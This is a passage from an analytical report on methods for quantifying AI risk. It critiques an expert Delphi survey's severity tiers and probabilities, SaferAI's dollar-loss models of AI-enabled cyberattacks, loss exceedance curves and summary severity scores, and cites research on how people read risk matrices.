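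Asking a series of conditional questions instead would not remove the problem. An interviewer could ask whether harm will be at least minor, then, if so, whether it will be at least substantial, and so on up the scale. Someone who answered 50% to all four questions would give catastrophe a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴), compared with 20% if they split the points evenly. Asking the same experts in both formats and discussing any large differences with them would at least show which answers they were willing to defend.

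### Who took part

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through direct invitations, referrals from other participants, a public form and professional networks. They could track responses only for the invitations and referrals. Of the 826 people they approached in those two ways, 163 (about 20%) completed the survey.

The researchers acknowledge that people who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about its dangers. Suppose the 80% who did not take part would have given dangerous capabilities a 10% chance of catastrophe on average. The mean for everyone approached would then be 0.2 × 21.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 12.3%. Their actual views are unknown, but with a response rate this low, a moderate difference in opinion between them and the respondents could change the result more than the published interval suggests.

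Most panel members who reported where they worked were in research, with 45% at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Only nine people worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. About 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America.

Experts also selected themselves by choosing which risks to rate. Someone who has spent years studying AI-enabled weapons probably took up the subject because it seemed dangerous, but she may also know about obstacles that outsiders overlook. One comparison in the study suggests that specialists are not always more alarmed than other experts. When all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24, but the severity ratings from people who claimed expertise in it put it only 20th. This is weak evidence because concern and severity are different measures. A better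 test would be to ask a random group of experts to rate risks outside their own fields.

#### Specialists and forecasters

The researchers chose specialists over generalists with a record of accurate predictions because they thought the generalists would lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. They accept that this choice may have made the probabilities less accurate. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions) do.

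Saeri and colleagues put comparable estimates from forecasting tournaments at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, at least 60 times lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, but they caution that the definitions differ. One tournament set its threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths, while a million was enough in the Delphi study. An outbreak that killed two million people would count only in the Delphi study, as would $100 billion of cybercrime that killed nobody. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore give very different answers to the two questions.

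They also describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This is weak support, because any estimate between about 2% and 100% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%. The Metaculus question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is a thousandth of the study's threshold for deaths and twice its threshold for losses.

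The numbers therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from differences between the two groups and how much from differences in the questions. Researchers could find out by giving specialists and forecasters the same tiers, period and instructions for adding up losses. If a gap remained, the two groups could exchange reasons, as the Delphi panel did. A gap would not by itself show that the specialists were wrong, since few forecasters have had the chance to build a track record on events this rare.

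### Harm from AI and harm from all sources

Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study's results in a forum post. In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk and not just AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate AI with those risks only because it is becoming part of almost everything.

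Suppose there is a 25% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 2030 if AI makes no further progress, and a 30% chance if it keeps improving. AI progress then raises the risk by 5 percentage points. But if most attackers use AI by 2030, an expert could also correctly say that there is more than a 20% chance of a catastrophic attack that involves AI. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know the 5-point increase, while one deciding how well to protect its power grid needs to know the total risk of 30%.

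A panel member had raised much the same problem while rating unequal performance across groups, asking whether the study meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI. The expert gave the example of a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. All of those deaths could count as harm from the formula, but the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance would not cover, in which case some of them would have died anyway.

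Grilo's doubt applies more to some risks than others. Cybercrime, inequality and environmental damage existed before modern AI, and one expert described the environmental risk as already severe without AI. A catastrophe from AI misalignment could not happen without AI, so its baseline is zero and the two ways of counting give the same answer.

The mitigation scenario avoids part of the problem, because if an expert includes the same ordinary cybercrime in both scenarios, it cancels out in the difference between them. The 9-point fall for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore be a better guide to what policy could achieve than the 21% is to what AI adds, although the size of the fall depends on which mitigations each expert had in mind.

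Researchers could answer Grilo's question by dividing experts at random into three groups. One would estimate the chance of catastrophic cyberattacks from any source, another would estimate the same chance if AI stopped improving today, and the third would answer the original question about AI. The difference between the first two averages would be an estimate of how much risk further AI progress adds. If that difference were much smaller than the third group's average, the experts answering the original question would have attributed to AI harm that was likely to happen anyway.

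## Tier boundaries and estimates without tiers

The probability of a catastrophe depends on where the catastrophic tier begins, and the expected loss depends on how far that tier extends. The designers of a severity scale choose both limits. Analysts can also estimate losses directly in dollars or deaths, without tiers, but that requires more data and a unit that fits the harm.

### The Delphi study's rubric

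Saeri and colleagues gave their panel a rubric that describes each tier for ten kinds of harm. The table shows four of the ten, with shortened wording.

| Tier | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
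| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

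The other six cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment and human rights.

The researchers adapted the rubric from two earlier frameworks. Hoffmann and Frase published the AI Harm Framework in 2023 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Simon Mylius, who also co-authored the Delphi study, published a set of harm severity scales in 2024. Saeri and colleagues call the result the best rubric they could find. They adjusted some thresholds after testing it with six experts, who thought aloud as they used it.

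The minor, substantial and severe tiers for money each span a factor of 100. The catastrophic tier starts at $100 billion and has no upper limit. The top two tiers for deaths each span much more than a factor of 100. The severe tier runs from about 100 deaths to a million, a factor of about 10,000, and the catastrophic tier runs from just over a million to everyone alive, a factor of about 8,000.

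A pandemic that kills two million people therefore shares a tier with human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Even if the two studies had covered the same period, their results would not be comparable, because the panel's experts did not have to say how much of the probability they gave the catastrophic tier was for extinction.

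### Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion

In the draft rubric, the catastrophic tier for financial loss began at $10 billion. The pilot showed that this was too low, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Research on global catastrophes also tends to use a threshold of at least $100 billion. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe tier at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits no tier, as they acknowledge. The property damage tiers have the same gap.

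An expert who thinks a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion is possible has to round it up or down. Suppose two experts both believe there is a 20% chance of losing more than $10 billion and a 10% chance of losing more than $100 billion. If one rounds down and the other rounds up, the first will report a 10% chance of catastrophe and the second a 20% chance. The study's best-known result is the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across that threshold.

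Cybercrime that costs $20 billion a year reaches the catastrophic tier over five years, but if an expert counts each year separately, it too falls in the gap.

Extending the severe tier to $100 billion would close the gap, but the tier would then span a factor of 1,000. A sixth tier for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion would close the gap without widening the severe tier, though experts would have one more number to estimate.

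### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

Putting deaths and dollars on the same scale implies an exchange rate between them wherever a new tier begins:

- substantial: 1 death or $1 million, so $1 million per death
- severe: 100 deaths or $100 million, so $1 million per death
- catastrophic: 1 million deaths or $100 billion, so $100,000 per death

With the draft threshold of $10 billion, the last figure would have been $10,000. The researchers chose round numbers separately for each kind of harm, and the rates follow from those numbers. They presumably did not mean to value a life a tenth as much in a catastrophe as in a smaller disaster.

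Other comparisons are harder to put into numbers. An authoritarian takeover, the extinction of a species and a financial loss of $100 million are all severe. The rubric places permanent authoritarian rule beside a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues suggest it might be closer to 100 million deaths. They think agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

These mismatches affect the results because each set of probabilities had to cover all ten kinds of harm. If a company leaks the addresses of two million people at a cost of $500,000, the leak is severe by the privacy descriptions but minor by the financial ones. A threshold that is too low for one kind of harm could therefore raise a risk's overall rating. The researchers also suspect that some experts focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. Two experts could then give the same probability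 of catastrophe while one was thinking of a financial crash and the other of the end of democracy.

The rubric did not cover some harms. For AI welfare, which concerns harm to AI systems themselves, the researchers told experts to adapt the descriptions for human rights. The experts found this difficult, and the researchers left that risk out of the main charts.

### What wide tiers cost

Probabilities over tiers put limits on the mean loss, since every loss lies between the edges of its tier. The table applies the rubric's edges to the malicious software release from the earlier sections, with an assumed maximum loss of $10 trillion per release.

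| Tier | Probability | Lowest contribution to the mean | Highest contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 70% | $7,000 | $700,000 |
| Substantial | 20% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Severe | 9% | $9 million | $900 million |
| Catastrophic | 1% | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Total | 100% | about $1.0 billion | about $101 billion |

The earlier estimate of $10.1 billion used a representative loss for each tier, such as $1 trillion for a catastrophe. An analyst who chose $300 billion for a catastrophe would get a mean of about $3.1 billion, and both estimates would be consistent with the experts' probabilities.

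Without the cap, the mean has no upper bound. An analyst could assume that a catastrophe costs $10 trillion or $50 trillion, and each extra trillion would add $10 billion to the mean.

A government can sometimes make a decision even when the range is wide. The $50 million safeguard in the earlier example lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. If the releases it keeps from being catastrophic are severe instead, it reduces the mean loss by at least $90 million (0.1% × the $90 billion gap between the two tiers). A government that cares only about the mean should therefore buy it wherever the losses fall within their tiers. If the safeguard cost $500 million, the decision would depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, which the tiers don't specify.

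### Splitting the top tier

The simplest way to narrow the range is to divide the catastrophic tier, for example into one tier for losses from $100 billion to $1 trillion and another for losses from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

| How experts divide the 1% | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic tier | $1.0 billion | $101 billion |
| 0.9% below $1 trillion, 0.1% above | $1.9 billion | $19.9 billion |
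| 0.5% below $1 trillion, 0.5% above | $5.5 billion | $55.9 billion |

The highest mean is now about ten times the lowest, instead of 100 times. Splitting the severe tier at $1 billion would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the catastrophic tier. If 8% of releases fell below the new boundary and 1% above it, the range would still be about $1.0 billion to $100 billion.

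Finer tiers help only if experts know enough to divide the probability among them. Otherwise, the tendency to give each tier an equal share could lead them to put 0.5% on each side of $1 trillion. An analyst would then conclude that the mean is at least $5.5 billion, although it could be as low as $1.9 billion if the correct split is 0.9% and 0.1%. The range would be narrower more because of how the form is laid out than because of what the experts know about large losses.

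Before adding a tier, researchers could check whether experts agree closely enough about costs for it to be useful. They could describe several disasters in detail, such as a week without electronic payments in three countries, and ask experts to estimate the cost of each. A boundary at $1 trillion would be worth having if estimates for the same disaster usually agreed to within a factor of three, but it would add little if they usually differed by a factor of 100.

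### Loss exceedance curves

A loss exceedance curve shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. The tiers provide only a few points on it. For the software release, these are:

- more than $1 million: 30%
- more than $100 million: 10%
- more than $10 billion: 1%
- more than $100 billion: 1%

The last two are equal because the rubric has no tier between them. Taken literally, their equality means a $50 billion loss cannot happen. The tiers give no further points above $100 billion.

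The area under the curve equals the mean loss. The millionth dollar is lost only if the total loss reaches $1 million, so the chance of losing it is the height of the curve at $1 million. Adding up the chances of losing each dollar gives the mean loss.

To complete the curve above $100 billion, an analyst has to decide how quickly larger losses become rarer. One common choice is a power law:

P(loss > x) = 1% × ($100 billion / x)ᵃ

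With a = 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. Higher values of a make huge losses rarer. The table shows three curves that agree with the tiers, and it counts any loss above $10 trillion as exactly $10 trillion.

| Value of a | Chance of more than $1 trillion | Chance of more than $10 trillion | Catastrophes' contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | $2.0 billion |
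| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | $5.6 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.32% | 0.1% | $19.0 billion |

For a = 1, the first $100 billion contributes 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion to the mean, and the area under the rest of the curve contributes $1 billion × ln(100), or $4.6 billion. Each tenfold increase in the cap would add another $2.3 billion, so without a cap the mean would be infinite. For a = 2, removing the cap would barely change the mean.

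A curve therefore still depends on a judgement about the largest losses, and there may be little evidence for that judgement. But the parameter a makes it explicit, so a critic can change the value and see the effect. With tiers, the same judgement is hidden in the choice of a representative loss.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has estimated losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks without using tiers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models that each estimate an average yearly loss in dollars. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in more detail.

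#### Choosing scenarios

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. There are five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable national hacking units. The team's lists would produce 560 combinations, so the team removed unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates, and favoured common attacks that AI seemed likely to help with. Nine scenarios remained, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large firms, sabotage of infrastructure, and state espionage.

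#### Four factors

The models calculate the expected loss as:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The table shows how modest changes in each factor can combine. The numbers are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 30 | 40 | 1.33 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 1.4 times |
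| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 times |
| Expected yearly loss | $60 million | $154 million | 2.57 times |

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities that each of its steps succeeds, given that the previous one did. The team divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods with 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. Three steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25% give a 5% chance overall. If AI makes each step 12% more likely to work, so that the first rises from 50% to 56%, the overall chance rises by about 40%, to 7%.

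As in a bowtie, smaller steps are easier to judge. But Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed model inevitably leaves out some routes an attacker could take. An expert who estimates the chance of the whole attack might allow for those routes without listing them.

#### Estimating the factors

The team first estimated every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, relying on police reports, security companies' data and past cases. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. As a test, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

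The team then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI, to estimate how AI would change each factor. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts assumed that a particular task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, then estimated the factor for attackers with access to that model. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

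Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. They made their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. A single model with ten factors and five levels of AI capability required 50 estimates from each expert, so the group covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

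#### Running the simulation

A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many times. Taking all the factors from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between them, since a person who expects more attackers may also expect more damage. The loss-of-control preprint, by contrast, drew every input independently.

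### What the models found

AI models available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The best model could solve about 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase, partly because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

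No single factor explained most of the increase across all scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The estimates are very uncertain. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms, the mean loss with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. In almost every scenario, the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the values, widened as the assumed AI capability increased.

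Claude's estimates for the same ransomware scenario implied a much smaller increase than the human experts' did, in places less than a tenth as large. Its success probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates for the other factors were up to 70% lower. Lowering three factors by 70% would reduce their product by 97%. The human experts may be wrong, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the eight scenarios estimated only by Claude may understate the risk.

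Expected losses fell in the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms. One reason is that Claude thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Another is a side effect of how it described uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the damage without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $4.5 million, the mean is $1.5 million. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. A range of $0.6 million to $2 million with the same most likely value has a mean of $1.1 million. AI would then appear to reduce the damage by 27%, only because the estimator left out the largest losses.

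The team advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The direction of the results is somewhat more reliable, though this too depends on Claude's judgement in eight of the nine scenarios. The team's models also include the assumptions that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their methods in response.

### Average years and bad years

The simulations produce a range of estimates for the average yearly loss. This is different from the range of losses that could happen in a year, so the output is not a loss exceedance curve.

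Suppose everyone agrees that a certain attack on infrastructure succeeds once a century on average and costs $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million a year, and because nobody is unsure about the inputs, every run of the simulation would give that figure. But about 99 years in 100 would cost nothing, and the other would usually cost $10 billion. A government deciding how much to keep in an emergency fund needs to know about the possible $10 billion loss, which the average hides.

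Murray and colleagues write that their method supports claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages. As they ran it, it supports the narrower claim that there is an X% probability that the *average* annual damage exceeds $Y. They mention a two-level simulation that could bridge the difference, but left it out to keep the first version simple. It would work as follows:

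1. Draw a value for each uncertain input, such as the rate of successful attacks.
2. Simulate a year by drawing the number of successful attacks and the damage from each, and add up the damage.
3. Repeat both steps many times, and count the share of simulated years in which the loss exceeds each amount.

Those shares form the exceedance curve. A reader could use it to work out the probability of any tier, such as losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, without asking the experts again.

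The second step needs a distribution for the damage from individual attacks, including extremely rare and costly ones, but the experts gave ranges for average values. Both papers acknowledge that these ranges may miss much of the risk when a few enormous losses make up most of the average, and recommend modelling those losses separately. Until someone does, a dollar estimate can be as uninformative about the worst outcomes as an open-ended tier.

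### The data that dollar estimates need

A model like SaferAI's needs data on how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often each step succeeds against different defences, and how much successful attacks cost. Criminals rarely publish such information, and when they do, they usually describe their successes. Victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations, and cannot report the ones they never notice. So analysts have especially little data on failed attempts, which they need to estimate success rates.

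The available data also goes out of date quickly. Ransom payments can change a lot from year to year, and criminals change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but increasingly it only steals them. A model of the older attack would need new steps and new damage estimates.

Another weakness is that neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although phishing had the largest estimated increase in risk. The team therefore had to assume that an AI model's skill at technical tasks also indicates how well it can deceive people.

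Adding up the nine scenarios also does not give the total cost of AI-enabled cybercrime. The team often had to narrow a scenario to find usable data, which excluded more attacks. One model covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, but most of the harm comes later, when the buyers use them. The team made only a rough model of one such use, ransomware.

### Harms without a common unit

Dollars suit ransomware because ransoms, repairs and lost business all have prices. Murray and colleagues used dollars for every scenario but acknowledged that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths. To include deaths, an analyst has to put a price on them. If sabotage of a power grid costs $5 billion and kills 2,000 people, the total is $7 billion at $1 million per death and $25 billion at $10 million per death. On the Delphi study's scale, the first figure is severe and the second falls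 in the gap.

Analysts can avoid putting a dollar value on a death by drawing separate curves for financial losses and deaths. Readers can then apply their own values, but they also need to know how often the two kinds of harm happen together. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion and a 1% chance of a million deaths could come from the same disaster or from two separate ones.

Separate curves do not help when there is nothing suitable to measure. An analyst could count the people living under authoritarian governments, but the count would be the same whether those governments fell after a month or lasted for centuries. Counting leaked records would give an email address the same weight as a psychiatric diagnosis.

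Gradual harms are difficult for a different reason. SaferAI's method follows a sequence of events from an attempt to a loss, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. If wages fall slowly across an economy, there is no attempt to count and no single step that succeeds or fails. Loss of control is also difficult because it has no version without AI to use as a baseline.

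Written tiers may be the best option available for harms like the collapse of democratic institutions, and they do not have to share a scale with deaths and financial losses. A survey could ask for one distribution over levels of democratic decline and another over financial losses, and publish both. That would take more of the experts' time, but nobody would have to put a dollar value on democratic decline first.

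## Summary scores and what readers take from them

A panel that rates 24 risks on five tiers produces 120 probabilities for each scenario. An official deciding which risks to address first or a journalist writing a headline will usually want something shorter. Analysts can reduce each distribution to a single number or a yes-or-no decision, but they have to choose what information to discard.

### The expected severity score

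The expected severity score is the average of the tier numbers, weighted by probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the Delphi results, gives the example of a risk that is 20% likely to be negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. With the tiers numbered from 1 to 5, multiplying each number by its probability gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, and the score is their sum, 2.55.

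The score uses all five probabilities, and it falls whenever a safeguard moves probability to a milder tier. However, it treats every step between tiers as equally large. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. If substantial harm costs $10 million and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, as in the malicious software example, the mean loss is $10 million for the first risk and $500 billion for the second.

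Averaging the tier numbers would make more sense if each tier cost a fixed multiple of the one below and readers cared only about orders of magnitude. Suppose the tiers cost $1,000, $100,000, $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion. The geometric mean of the lowest and highest is $10 million, so in this sense an even chance of either matches a certain loss at the middle tier. But a government that had to pay would hardly be indifferent between them, because the even chance would cost it $50 billion on average.

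The tie also depends on the numbering, because the tier names fix only the order. If an analyst numbered the tiers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, the certain harm would score 4 and the even chance 3.5. With 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the certain harm would score 3 and the even chance 5.5.

The chart plots each risk's score against its chance of causing at least substantial harm, which is 50% in the example. MIT FutureTech describes risks in the upper right as needing immediate attention. The second axis makes the comparison above worse. The two risks have the same score, but the certain harm has a 100% chance of being at least substantial and the even chance has only a 50% chance, so the certain harm appears higher on the chart despite its far smaller mean loss.

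The axes also overlap. The score equals 1 plus the exceedance probabilities for the four tiers above negligible:

1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55

The 50% chance of at least substantial harm therefore counts on both axes, while the chance of catastrophe adds only 0.05 to the score.

In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (unsafe releases by developers or states racing each other) both scored 3.49, although Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophe for one and 16.6% for the other. False information scored 3.44, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. At $1 trillion per catastrophe, the gap between 12.8% and 21.5% adds $87 billion to the mean loss, but the corresponding scores differ by only 0.05.

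### Tail measures, percentiles and limits

The table compares several summaries for three invented risks. The probabilities are for the worst harm in the next five years. Fraud has the same distribution as the example in the chart, and the mean losses use the representative losses from the malicious software example.

| | Fraud | Ransomware | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 20% | 10% | 45% |
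| Minor | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Substantial | 30% | 35% | 10% |
| Severe | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Expected severity score | 2.55 | 2.82 | 2.17 |
| Substantial or worse | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 90th percentile | Severe | Severe | Catastrophic |
| Mean loss from the worst event | $50 billion | $70 billion | $120 billion |

Sabotage has the lowest score and the lowest chance of substantial harm, but the highest chance of catastrophe and the highest mean loss.

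The chance of substantial harm or worse is useful to an agency that has to respond whenever harm reaches that level and wants to know how busy it will be. It is a poor guide to total damage, because a $2 million loss and a $2 trillion loss count equally.

The chance of catastrophe tracks the mean loss much better here, since catastrophes account for nearly all of that loss. But a risk that was certain to cause severe but not catastrophic harm would rank last, because its chance of catastrophe would be zero. This measure also depends entirely on the probability that experts find hardest to estimate, and the catastrophe tier covers everything from $100 billion in losses to human extinction.

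A percentile summarizes risk as a tier instead of a probability. The 90th percentile is the mildest tier for which there is at least a 90% chance that harm will be no worse. It resembles the worst credible outcome, except that the analyst has to state how unlikely an outcome must be before she ignores it. It also doesn't require assigning numbers to the tiers. However, a percentile can change abruptly. If the chance of catastrophic fraud doubled from 5% to 10%, and the chance of severe fraud fell by the same amount, the 90th percentile would still be severe. If the chance of catastrophic fraud then rose by another tenth of a percentage point, the 90th percentile would become catastrophic.

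An organisation can also skip the single number and set a maximum acceptable frequency for each tier. Hartsell and colleagues include such a limit for each severity class in their bowtie method for self-driving vehicles. They also suggest that a car could stop if its estimated risk passes a preset threshold.

The next table applies invented, very lax limits to the three risks. It converts the five-year probabilities to average intervals between events, assuming a constant rate.

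| | Limit | Fraud | Ransomware | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial or worse | Every 6 years | 7.2 years | 5.5 years | 14 years |
| Severe or worse | Every 20 years | 22 years | 17 years | 22 years |
| Catastrophic | Every 80 years | 97 years | 69 years | 39 years |

Fraud stays within all three limits, ransomware exceeds all three, and sabotage exceeds only the limit for catastrophes. An official can see which part of each risk to reduce, and the rarity of smaller losses from sabotage does not offset its frequent catastrophes.

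The limits do not show whether ransomware or sabotage is worse. Whether a risk meets them also depends on how broadly the analyst defines it. If she split ransomware into attacks on hospitals and attacks on banks, each accounting for half the events in every tier, both would meet every limit even though the total danger was the same.

### When every score agrees

The choice of score makes no difference to the ranking when one risk stochastically dominates another, meaning that the first risk's exceedance probability is at least as high at every tier and higher for at least one.

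| This tier or worse | Fraud | Ransomware | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80% | 90% | 55% |
| Substantial | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Severe | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Catastrophic | 5% | 7% | 12% |

Ransomware dominates fraud. To see why every reasonable score agrees, let v₁ to v₅ be any numbers that increase from negligible to catastrophic. The average score is then:

v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × P(minor or worse) + (v₃ − v₂) × P(substantial or worse) + (v₄ − v₃) × P(severe or worse) + (v₅ − v₄) × P(catastrophic)

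Each bracket is positive and ransomware has the higher probability in every term, so its total is higher whether the tiers are valued from 1 to 5, in dollars or on any other scale that keeps them in order. An official can therefore rank ransomware above fraud without deciding how much worse a catastrophe is than severe harm.

Dominance does not rank fraud and sabotage. Fraud is more likely to cause at least minor or at least substantial harm, while sabotage is more likely to end in catastrophe. Subtracting one total from the other shows that sabotage scores higher if:

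0.07 × (v₅ − v₄) > 0.25 × (v₂ − v₁) + 0.20 × (v₃ − v₂)

If the two lower steps are equal, sabotage ranks above fraud only when the step from severe to catastrophic is more than about 6.4 times as large as either of them. Numbering the tiers from 1 to 5 makes all the steps equal, so fraud ranks higher. In dollars, the step from severe to catastrophic is about 100,000 times the step from minor to substantial, so sabotage ranks higher. Two officials who accept the same probabilities but rank these risks differently disagree about how much worse a catastrophe is than lesser harms.

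Dominance also cannot rank dangerous capabilities against competitive dynamics. Their published average scores are equal, even though dangerous capabilities has a higher chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics must therefore be more likely to reach at least one of the lower tiers, since otherwise its score would be lower. Which of the two is worse depends on the value of avoiding a catastrophe, which the panel's probabilities don't include.

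### How people read risk matrices

A good summary is of little use if people misread it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments that tested several designs with British adults.

The first experiment had 1,426 participants, a sample representative of the UK population by age and sex. They read about hypothetical flood risks, labelled A and B, with the likelihood bands of the UK's national register and five impact tiers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats:

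- a standard matrix with rectangular cells
- a matrix with square cells
- a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner
- a short paragraph of text

Everyone answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely. They then answered 18 harder ones, which required them to understand that the steps on the scales were unequal. For example, they had to say which of two risks a council had reduced more.

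People did well on the basic questions. On the harder ones, they averaged only 7.6 out of 18 with the standard matrix, 7.2 with square cells, 7.8 with growing cells and 7.2 with a paragraph of text. Only people who saw the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than those who read the paragraph, by about half a question.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the scales. Some people saw categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each step was a fivefold increase. The average score on the harder questions was 7.6 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the 1-to-625 labels. The improvement remained large when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the labels. Changing the shape of the cells had a much smaller effect, and people did not score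 significantly higher with growing cells than with standard ones.

People who saw the unfamiliar labels did slightly worse on the basic questions. Somewhat more participants preferred the ordinary numbers (42%) than the unequal ones (35%), so people's preferred design may not be the one they understand best. Specialists can also struggle with such scales. In a survey of professional ecologists that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for ordinary scales.

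These results are a reason for caution about the expected severity score, which uses the same 1-to-5 numbering that led to the lower marks. Numbers that grow faster from tier to tier would work better for financial losses, where most tiers span a factor of 100. They would be harder to justify for harms such as election interference and authoritarian takeover, because nobody has measured how much worse one is than the other. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is.

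The experiments showed each risk in a single cell rather than as a distribution over severity tiers, and the researchers list the display of uncertainty among the questions for future work. A direct test could give one group the summary scores for fraud and sabotage, 2.55 and 2.17, and give another group all five probabilities for each risk, then ask both groups which risk is more likely to end in catastrophe. People who saw only the scores would presumably choose fraud, which is wrong. The test would show how many people in the second group answered correctly, and whether five numbers per risk were too many.

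### The Delphi study in the press

The study's headline result was that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a reference level for comparing distributions and say it is not an objective threshold. But they write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade press article, repeats the count and the claim about tolerability.

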